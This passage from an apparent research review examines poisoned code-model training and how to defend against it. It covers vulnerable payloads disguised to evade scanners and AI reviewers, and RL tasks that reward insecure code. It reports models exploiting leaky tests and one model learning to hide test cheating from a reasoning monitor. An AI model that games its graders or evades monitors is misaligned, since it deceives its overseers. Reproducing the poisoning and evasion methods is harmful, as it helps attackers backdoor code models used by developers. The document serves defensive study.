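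The attack's trigger is a long set of instructions, which a victim is unlikely to type by accident, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method only works for harmful requests so far. They did not try to make a model write vulnerable code, and they did not grade the answers with a scanner.

### Training on tests that accept wrong code

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides evidence about what happens when a grader's flaw is unintentional. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter code model on 250 Python tasks, grading it with either the original tests, about three per task, or about 105 generated tests per task. Each set of tests was used in five runs of 400 steps. Zhang registered the main comparison before running it, which makes selective reporting less likely.

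On new tasks, the model trained with the larger test set did only 0.2 percentage points better, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.4 to 0.7. The original tests had nevertheless rewarded plenty of bad code. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded answers that failed the larger test set and judged that 48% were genuinely wrong. (Most of the others failed because of problems with the larger test set or with time limits.)

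The share of rewarded answers that failed the larger test set stayed near 15% throughout training. It also didn't grow in separate 800-step runs on two other models, although one of those comparisons was too imprecise to rule out modest growth. The untrained models already made most of the same characteristic mistakes, so training seems to have preserved existing errors without teaching new ones. This fits the theory for neutral tests, since right and wrong answers that both pass get the same reward.

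In 12% to 14% of groups with at least one passing answer, however, every passing answer failed the larger test set, so all the positive advantage went to wrong code. These groups resemble the poisoned group in the example above, and it is somewhat reassuring that the problem didn't grow. But the flaws were accidents scattered across unrelated tasks, and many different wrong programs could exploit them. An attacker could make many tasks reward the same payload, which Li and colleagues' results suggest is much more dangerous. The models also had at most 1.5 billion parameters and may have been too weak to discover a sophisticated disguise.

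### Wrong fixes in published training data

Flawed tests are also common in larger software tasks. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined records of an AI agent's work that developers had selected for fine-tuning a coding model because the code passed each task's tests. Rajan ran 873 of these solutions alongside the reference fixes, and 19.4% behaved differently from the fix in a situation the task described.

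That figure is an upper bound on the share of wrong fixes, because many of the differences were harmless, such as a change in formatting. A language model reviewed the differences and judged that 6.9% of the 873 solutions were wrong, and further model reviews gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No human checked these verdicts. One of the wrong fixes removed the HTTPS and signature-method checks from a login service, so at least one security flaw has already passed tests and entered real training data.

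An attacker may therefore not need to tamper with a test, because many ordinary tests already accept bad code. Stronger models are also better at finding such code. When Rajan asked models to write wrong solutions that would pass, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22% of 49 tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 58%. But both models were told to look for wrong solutions and could see part of the correct one, so these rates aren't estimates of $p$. The audit also involved no training, so it can't show whether flawed examples like these make a model's code less secure.

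### The missing end-to-end test

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a model by reinforcement learning on poisoned coding tasks with a scanner among the graders. The closest is probably *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026), which describes attacks on coding agents that improve themselves by rewriting their own instructions or tools after seeing their scores on a set of tasks. The underlying model's weights don't change.

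In the main attack, the agents had to write code that fetched data from a server. The test servers used certificates that a secure program would reject, so only code that disabled the certificate check could pass. Roesner and Kohno then gave the agents ordinary tasks where the check should have stayed on. Two of the three agent systems disabled it in all 30 solutions in every poisoned run, but never did so after training on a clean version of the tasks. The third system was vulnerable only after the researchers changed one of its internal prompts, and only with one of the three models they tried.

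Roesner and Kohno had hoped to plant vulnerabilities without directly rewarding them, but the most effective tasks were those that only insecure code could pass. The attack also worked best with insecure code that the models could already write, and was much less effective with a custom backdoor. Both results are consistent with the exploration barrier, although these agents learn by a different mechanism.

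No scanner graded the agents' code, and Roesner and Kohno note that ordinary static analysis would easily find the disabled checks. If a scanner had been one of the graders, the agents would have had to find a way to hide the disabled checks before they could score anything on the poisoned tasks.

Researchers could gauge this risk before training anything by giving a capable model a few hundred poisoned tasks, sampling thousands of answers, and counting how many pass the tests and the scanners but remain exploitable. If the rate were around 0.1%, 200 tasks might provide several chances to reinforce a payload. If it were closer to one in a million, the attacker would probably have to poison an earlier stage of training first.

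## Tests of defenses against an attacker who knows the scanners

Disguising a payload changes how it looks but must leave the flaw working, so a grader that attacks the running program should catch vulnerable code that every scanner has passed. Researchers have also trained reviewers against an adapting attacker, found faster ways to write scanner rules, searched finished models for planted payloads, and repaired faulty graders while training continued. They have tested few of these defenses against an attacker who knew about them, so interpreting the results requires considering how such an attacker could respond.

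### Rewards that depend on a working exploit

When Pahwa and colleagues trained models to hide vulnerabilities from reviewing models, the reward for a hidden vulnerability was

$$R = F\,(1-q)$$

Here $q$ is the average confidence that four reviewing models place in the right answer. The factor $F$ is 1 if the change builds, passes the tests, completes its programming task and contains a flaw that a real attack can exploit, and 0 otherwise. If $F$ is 1 and the reviewers are on average 68% confident that the change is vulnerable, it scores 0.32. A change whose flaw can't be exploited scores 0, regardless of the reviewers' confidence.

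This condition excludes many attempts. Early in the project, the exploit worked on only 72% of the changes that had passed every other check, even though the model had been given a location where the attack was known to be possible.

A developer training an ordinary code model would use the same test but take reward away when the exploit works. The extra computation can be small. If the application is already running for its functional tests, Pahwa and colleagues' attack adds a single request. Writing a working attack for each type of weakness beforehand is the larger burden.

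*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system in which a language model writes the attacks. For each function, the model writes several short scripts, called probes, that run the function with hostile input or in a prepared environment. A probe might plant a marked secret file outside the folder that the function is allowed to read. The probes don't state the correct result. Other software records what happens, and a fixed set of detectors checks for signs of a successful attack, such as the marked secret in the function's output.

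A badly written probe could make safe code look vulnerable by replacing the function under test or by reading the secret file itself. FALCON discards any probe whose evidence it can't trace to the function. In tests on whole repositories, it discarded 11% of about 24,500 probes. When a probe exposes a flaw, the model that wrote the code receives the input that triggered it and a record of what happened.

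Le and colleagues also used FALCON as a grader. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with GRPO on the same 655 tasks that Yao and colleagues used for REAL, weighting unit tests and security equally. The next table shows how often the trained models passed both the functional and the safety tests on 164 new tasks. None of the graders used those safety tests.

| Source of the security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
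|---|---|---|
| REAL's detector | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM, a model trained to score code security | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL's detector and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL's detector | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

This is a fairer test of REAL than scoring its models with its own detector, and FALCON did clearly better. Adding either of the other graders to FALCON improved the results further, so a scanner can still help a developer who has exploit tests. Combining the two graders that don't run attacks did not improve the results.

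With the 3B model, the reward from REAL's detector kept rising during training while the score on new tasks eventually fell. This could mean that the model learned to satisfy the detector without removing the flaws. But the score also requires working code, so the model may instead have overfitted the 655 training tasks, each of which it saw about 50 times. Le and colleagues trained no model on unit tests alone, so the table doesn't show how much REAL's detector helped compared with no security reward.

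### Flaws that no probe triggers

FALCON gives code full security marks unless a probe exposes a flaw, even if every probe fails to run properly. Le and colleagues chose this rule so that training wouldn't penalize correct code, but an attacker can get full marks for flawed code as long as the probes don't trigger the flaw.

FALCON is better at recognizing a violation than at finding an input that triggers one. On the attacks that come with the CWEval benchmark, its fixed checks recognized 97.4% of the violations and raised false alarms on 2.3% of the safe runs. When GPT-5.4 wrote both the code and the probes, one probe per task exposed an apparent flaw in 20% of the tasks, and 10 to 20 probes did so in 40%. Probes from a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, never exposed one in more than 17%. A developer who saves money by using a weak model to write probes while training a strong code model may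 therefore miss many flaws.

The model that writes the probes can also test for the wrong type of weakness. Telling GPT-5.4 the correct type didn't help it, but naming a wrong one cut its success rate from 27% to 17%. An attacker who writes the task description could in principle steer the probes in a similar way. They could also make the flaw depend on an unusual input that no probe is likely to contain, but the extra condition makes the payload longer, more conspicuous to a human reader and probably harder for a model to learn.

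Reusing probes makes evasion easier. To save money, Le and colleagues had a small model write one set of probes per training task and reused it throughout. They acknowledge that a model could specialize in passing those probes and suggest writing new ones periodically.

Many weaknesses have no ready exploit test. FALCON's 21 detectors cover 33 CWEs, including SQL injection, path traversal and some missing permission checks. They appear to cover only one of the three payloads in CodeBreaker's main experiments, the one that lets an attacker's script run in a web page. None tests for the other two, a disabled certificate check and a server that accepts connections on all network addresses. FALCON can also have a language model judge the record of a run, which might catch these cases, but Le and colleagues turned this off for reinforcement learning to avoid false alarms.

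Pahwa and colleagues' exploits have similar gaps, as none covers flaws that need several steps, depend on the program's earlier state, or arise only when several separate changes combine. However, running the program can test for some missing checks that scanners can't detect. Six of their applications had working attacks for flaws such as a skipped step in an order process, a changed price, or a single-use token that works twice. A language model proposed 206 places for such flaws, and the attack worked as required in 78 of them. The attack tests relied on knowledge of what each application was supposed to forbid, which a tester would have to infer for an arbitrary public repository.

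Whole repositories are generally harder to secure than short programs. When GPT-5.4 mini used FALCON's counterexamples to repair programs on CWEval over up to five rounds, the share that were both correct and safe rose from 61% to 87%. When coding agents edited real repositories with the same help, the share of tasks that met the security criteria rose by only 3 to 5 percentage points, to between 17% and 25% depending on the model.

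When a training task comes from an outside contributor, the exploit test runs in an environment that the contributor may have prepared. An attacker could therefore try to make the environment block the exploit while leaving the code vulnerable. To prevent this, a developer would have to rebuild the environment from trusted parts, which makes outside tasks more work to use.

### Reviewers trained against an adapting attacker

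Pahwa and colleagues mainly wanted to train the reviewers, which read a code change and judge whether it introduces a flaw. They measured the reviewers' balanced accuracy, which averages the share of vulnerable changes flagged and the share of safe changes cleared, so guessing scores 50%.

| Reviewer | Application used in training | Four unseen applications |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model without security training | 61.4% | 55.9% |
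| Supervised training on known flaws | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| One reviewer and one attacker, both adapting | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| Four reviewers and four attackers, all adapting | 87.0% | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, weights unchanged | 71.2% | 60.4% |

The last 7B reviewer beat supervised training by 5.5 points on unseen applications, which were written in three programming languages that the adversarial training hadn't used. Most of the gain depended on the attackers adapting, since a reviewer trained against a frozen attacker reached only 60.8%. Training on six more applications, with more types of flaw, raised the score to 67.6%. The largest improvement was in broken authorization, where the score rose from 61.7% to 69.0%.

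But 64.8% is a low score for a grader. It means the reviewer flags vulnerable changes only about 30 percentage points more often than safe ones. If it erred equally often on both, it would clear 35% of the vulnerable changes. If its misses were also independent, at least one of eight vulnerable rollouts would pass about 97% of the time. Training would still favour safe code on average, but a payload would often get full marks.

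The reviewer is even less suitable for finding rare poison in a large dataset. On the application it had trained on, it flagged 84% of vulnerable changes and 10% of the others. At those rates, 31% of its alerts would be correct if 5% of changes were vulnerable, but fewer than 2% would be correct if only 0.2% were, which is about the share of poison in CodeBreaker's training set.

Reviewers that were updated during training roughly kept pace with the attackers, while fixed reviewers became much easier to evade. Against the reviewers from the start of training, the share of attempts that produced a working exploit and escaped detection rose from 19% to 37%. Against the current reviewers, which were trained alongside the attackers, it stayed at around 14%.

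The simulated attackers could change how they hid a flaw but, unlike a real attacker, couldn't choose a new type of flaw. A real attacker with a copy of the reviewer could also train against it in private, so a developer would have good reason not to publish its weights. One training run of the 7B system took about eight hours on a machine with four GPUs, mostly spent building and attacking applications. The method needs only modest computing power, but it also needs applications with attacks already known to work.

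### How well newer models audit code

GPT-4 missed many of CodeBreaker's more heavily disguised payloads, but it is now an old model. Yan and colleagues, some of whom helped create CodeBreaker, tested newer models on 300 vulnerable programs made with CodeBreaker's methods. They disguised half of the programs to evade only scanners and the other half to evade GPT-4 as well. This table shows the share that each model identified, first when asked to list up to three vulnerabilities and then when asked about the specific weakness.

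| Model | Disguised from scanners, open question | Disguised from scanners, weakness named | Disguised from GPT-4, open question | Disguised from GPT-4, weakness named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.0% | 67.3% | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.7% | 100% | 94.7% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 99.3% | 88.7% | 100% |

Disguises from 2024 would therefore give an attacker little protection against a developer who checks training data with a recent model. But all 300 programs were vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would also have scored 100%. The test shows that newer models recognize the disguised flaws, but not whether they can tell flawed code from safe code.

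Le and colleagues' results on CWEval suggest that false alarms are still a serious problem. They gave several models the source code of programs with known test results.

| Check | Vulnerable code flagged | Safe code flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 33.6% | 18.0% | 15.6 points |
| GPT-5 mini, reading the code | 70.1% | 51.0% | 19.1 points |
| GPT-5.2, reading the code | 72.0% | 50.4% | 21.5 points |
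| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reading the code | 73.1% | 37.3% | 35.8 points |
| FALCON's fixed checks, watching the attack run | 97.4% | 2.3% | 95.1 points |

GPT-5 mini, which found almost all of the disguised payloads, flagged half of the safe code here. As a grader, it would separate vulnerable from safe code only slightly better than CodeQL. Some of these false alarms may be real flaws, because each label reflects only one test, and a program can pass one test while failing another. FALCON's checks, in the last row, also had an unfair advantage because they were given an attack already aimed at the right weakness.

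Finding flaws in a whole repository is harder still. Pahwa and colleagues trained a larger, 9-billion-parameter reviewer to do this and tested it on VulnGym, a collection of publicly reported flaws. For each flaw, a model has to give the file and approximate line where untrusted input enters and where it does damage. The reviewer found 23 of 172 flaws, compared with 7 before training. It found 1 of the 31 hardest, while the best published agent found 7. These tests used models from earlier in 2026, and the strongest current ones may do considerably better.

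A reviewer's accuracy can also fall once another model learns from its verdicts. In Le and colleagues' repair experiment, GPT-5.4 mini revised its programs over five rounds using verdicts from a language model that reviewed the code. The share of programs that the reviewer rated secure rose by 16 percentage points, but the share that passed the benchmark's functional and security tests didn't change. When the feedback came from CodeQL instead, the share that passed rose by 6.7 points. A language model may therefore give less useful feedback than CodeQL even if it is better at detecting disguised code.

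In a more extreme case from a different setting, Lu and colleagues at Tencent trained a coding model while a larger model read its reasoning and penalized signs of cheating on the tests. After 67 training steps, the larger model detected less than 1% of the cheating. Attackers can also mislead AI reviewers through what they write in or around the code.

### Scanner rules written by a language model

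A disguised vulnerability often evades a scanner because no rule matches its rewritten form, so it matters how quickly new rules can be written. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes MoCQ, which uses a language model to write rules for the code analyzers CodeQL and Joern.

Language models often write invalid rules because these analyzers use large, specialized rule languages that are unfamiliar to the models. MoCQ therefore limits the model to a small part of the language and runs each draft on known vulnerable code. If the draft crashes or misses the flaw, MoCQ traces where the rule went wrong and reports this to the model. It also has the model broaden rules that match only the exact example and narrow rules that flag safe code.

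An example from Li and colleagues shows how easily a hand-written rule can miss a variant of a flaw. The flaw, prototype pollution, lets an attacker change properties that many objects in a JavaScript program share. An expert-written rule took about three weeks to draft and another month to refine, but it looked for two separate steps and missed code that performed both in a single expression. CodeQL's official rule had the same gap.

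MoCQ produced rules within hours. Li and colleagues report that these rules detected 12 types of weakness in C and C++, Java, PHP and JavaScript about as well as rules written by experts. MoCQ also found 46 patterns that experts had missed, and the maintainers of the analyzers have adopted five of them. Its rules uncovered 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real applications.

These results show that much of the delay in updating scanners is avoidable. But MoCQ needs an example of a flaw before it can write a rule, so on its own it responds only to disguises that somebody has already found. A developer could create examples in advance by running a rewriting loop like CodeBreaker's on known vulnerabilities and giving the results to MoCQ. An attacker could run the same loop against a published rule to find a form that the rule still misses. CodeBreaker needed only three or four rounds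 to find ten such forms, so the attacker would probably still be faster.

Inexpensive scanner rules may help more if the developer keeps them private. Writing a scanner in-house used to be too expensive for many developers, but a language model could lower the cost enough to make it affordable. The benefit would depend on how much the private rules differ from public ones, as it did for the held-out scanners in CodeBreaker.

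### Searching a finished model for payloads

CodeScan, from Yan and colleagues' 2026 paper, checks the trained model instead of its training data. It relies on memorization. A poisoned model given the first word or symbol of its payload tends to write the rest, even without the trigger.

The defender chooses a type of weakness and collects 20 ordinary prompts that should lead to safe code. CodeScan adds one possible first token to all 20 prompts, collects the completions, and reduces each line to its structure by ignoring variable names and values. It then repeats this with other tokens. If many completions share a structure, a language model judges whether the shared code contains the weakness. This judgment is necessary because code is naturally repetitive. For example, almost any model given the word "month" will list the months of the year.

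Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 84 poisoned models with 7 billion parameters and 27 clean ones. It flagged all 84 and recovered the correct payload from 81. It also flagged two of the clean models. The paper doesn't give a separate score for CodeBreaker, which accounted for 36 of the poisoned models. But two of the three failures involved TrojanPuzzle, so CodeScan must have recovered the correct payload from at least 35 of the 36.

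This is the best result of any defense against CodeBreaker, but the test conditions favoured the defender. The defender already knew which weakness to look for. The 20 prompts came from CodeBreaker's own test data, so they closely matched the situations the attack targeted. Yan and colleagues also told the language model to ignore one insecure way of opening a network connection, because clean models often wrote it too.

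The researchers also tried several ways to evade CodeScan. Using less poisoned data didn't work, because CodeScan could recover the payload even when the attack rarely succeeded. In another test, which involved only one model, GPT-5 disguised the payload so that it wouldn't detect the payload itself, but CodeScan still recovered it.

Using several payloads at once was more successful. Yan and colleagues trained a model on three versions of the web page payload with the same trigger, and CodeScan found two of them but missed the most heavily disguised one. With the trigger present, the missed version appeared among the model's first five suggestions for 2 of 20 prompts, and the other two appeared for 8 and 2. Splitting the poison among many versions therefore makes each one harder to find but also makes the attack less reliable.

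An attacker could also choose a weakness that isn't on the defender's list. The search took an average of 58 minutes per weakness on an attacked model. It can take much longer on a clean model, because it ends early only if it finds something, and Yan and colleagues stopped it after six hours. Checking one clean model for every weakness in the CWE Top 25 could therefore take up to 150 hours. A large developer can easily run that check for a major release, but covering hundreds of CWEs would also require suitable prompts for each.

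The experiments planted payloads by fine-tuning models on many near-identical examples. A payload that a model discovers during reinforcement learning may instead take several forms, which would give CodeScan a weaker pattern to detect.

### Repairing graders during training

Lu and colleagues tried to fix faulty graders as a model exploited them. When a rollout passes the tests in a suspicious way, it keeps its reward, so the model has no immediate incentive to hide what it did. Their system then sends the task to an AI agent for repair, and later rollouts use the corrected version.

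A repair has to pass three checks. It can't change the task description or weaken the existing tests. The suspicious rollout must fail on the repaired task. The reference solution and earlier rollouts that appeared honest must still pass. If the suspicious rollout is actually correct, no repair should satisfy both of the last two checks, because a change that makes one correct solution fail should make the others fail too.

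Lu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 software repositories with deliberate loopholes. Without a defense, 36.9% of all rollouts during training passed by cheating, compared with 0.06% with online repair and 0.14% when the same detectors were used to penalize the model. The main advantage of repair was that the model learned to solve more new tasks. It solved 46.7% of them within eight attempts, compared with 38.3% for the penalized model and 21.7% for the one without a defense. Removing every suspicious task failed because it eliminated 251 of the 256 tasks and most of the remaining rollouts still cheated.

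The loopholes let the model do things like change the tests or read leaked answers, neither of which a disguised payload does. The most relevant part of the system generates five new inputs from the task description and compares how the passing rollouts behave on them. If the rollouts behave differently, the agent can write a new test. Versions A and B of the order lookup would behave differently if one of the inputs were the name O'Reilly, but the comparison would miss a payload that works normally on all five inputs.

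A poisoned reference solution could also defeat the repair. Suppose an attacker's task includes version A as its reference solution. Version A would fail a new test that requires the program to find O'Reilly's orders, so the third check would reject the test. The agent also runs the reference solution to work out the correct result for a new test. In the worst case, the repaired task could then require the vulnerable version's behaviour, unless an earlier safe rollout blocked the change.

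Lu and colleagues also built a variant that uses only earlier rollouts and no reference solution. This would remove the attacker's direct influence on the repair, but those rollouts could be vulnerable too. A developer would probably have to add exploit tests to the detectors and verify the reference solutions independently to make the method useful against poison. The repair agent in these experiments was a 32-billion-parameter model that ran alongside training, so the method requires extra computation throughout the run.

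### Who moves last, and what each move costs

Months can pass between an attacker publishing poisoned code and a developer training on it, so the developer can check the code with tools that didn't exist when the attacker tested the disguise. A newer model can make a large difference, as GPT-5 mini did with CodeBreaker's disguises. The developer can also recheck the data and the finished model whenever a better tool appears. But this advantage lasts only until the attacker publishes new poison tested on the newer tool.

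During reinforcement learning, the order is reversed. The developer chooses the graders first, and the model then produces millions of answers and learns from the verdicts. The model can find a gap in the graders, and training can reinforce answers that exploit it, without any further action by the attacker. To respond, the developer has to change the graders while training continues, by repairing tasks, writing new probes or updating the reviewer.

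The attacker also needs a way to test whether their poison evades detection. They can run public scanners, or train a small model on the poison and examine it with a method like CodeScan. They can't run a private reviewer, private probes or a private list of weaknesses, but they can build imitations and hope that poison that evades these will also evade the originals. A developer can lose the advantage of keeping checks private by revealing too much about their results. For example, if a marketplace that accepts training tasks told contributors exactly why it rejected one, an attacker could submit tasks to learn what the private checks detect. Limiting submissions and giving vague reasons would slow the attacker down, but it would also make it harder for honest contributors to fix their mistakes.

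The developer can query the poisoned model as often as they like. But they don't know the trigger or the type of weakness, so they have to search many possibilities, while the attacker needs only one.

An attacker can develop a disguise once and copy it into many files or tasks, while the developer has to check every rollout. If a training run has 100,000 tasks with eight rollouts each, and an exploit grader uses five to ten probes per rollout, grading requires 4 to 8 million separate program runs. Reusing probes saves the work of writing them, but they still have to be run on each rollout. A developer can reduce the number of runs by using exploit tests only on rollouts that have already passed the unit tests and scanners, which are also the ones where a disguised payload would get full marks.

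Adding another scanner of a familiar kind forces the attacker to make only a few more rewriting attempts. A different kind of check restricts the payload. If the code must evade scanners, survive exploit tests and look ordinary to a reviewer, the attacker has fewer usable flaws and needs longer disguises, which CodeBreaker's poisoned models wrote less often. Mixed defenses may therefore reduce the attack's reliability more than they raise its financial cost.
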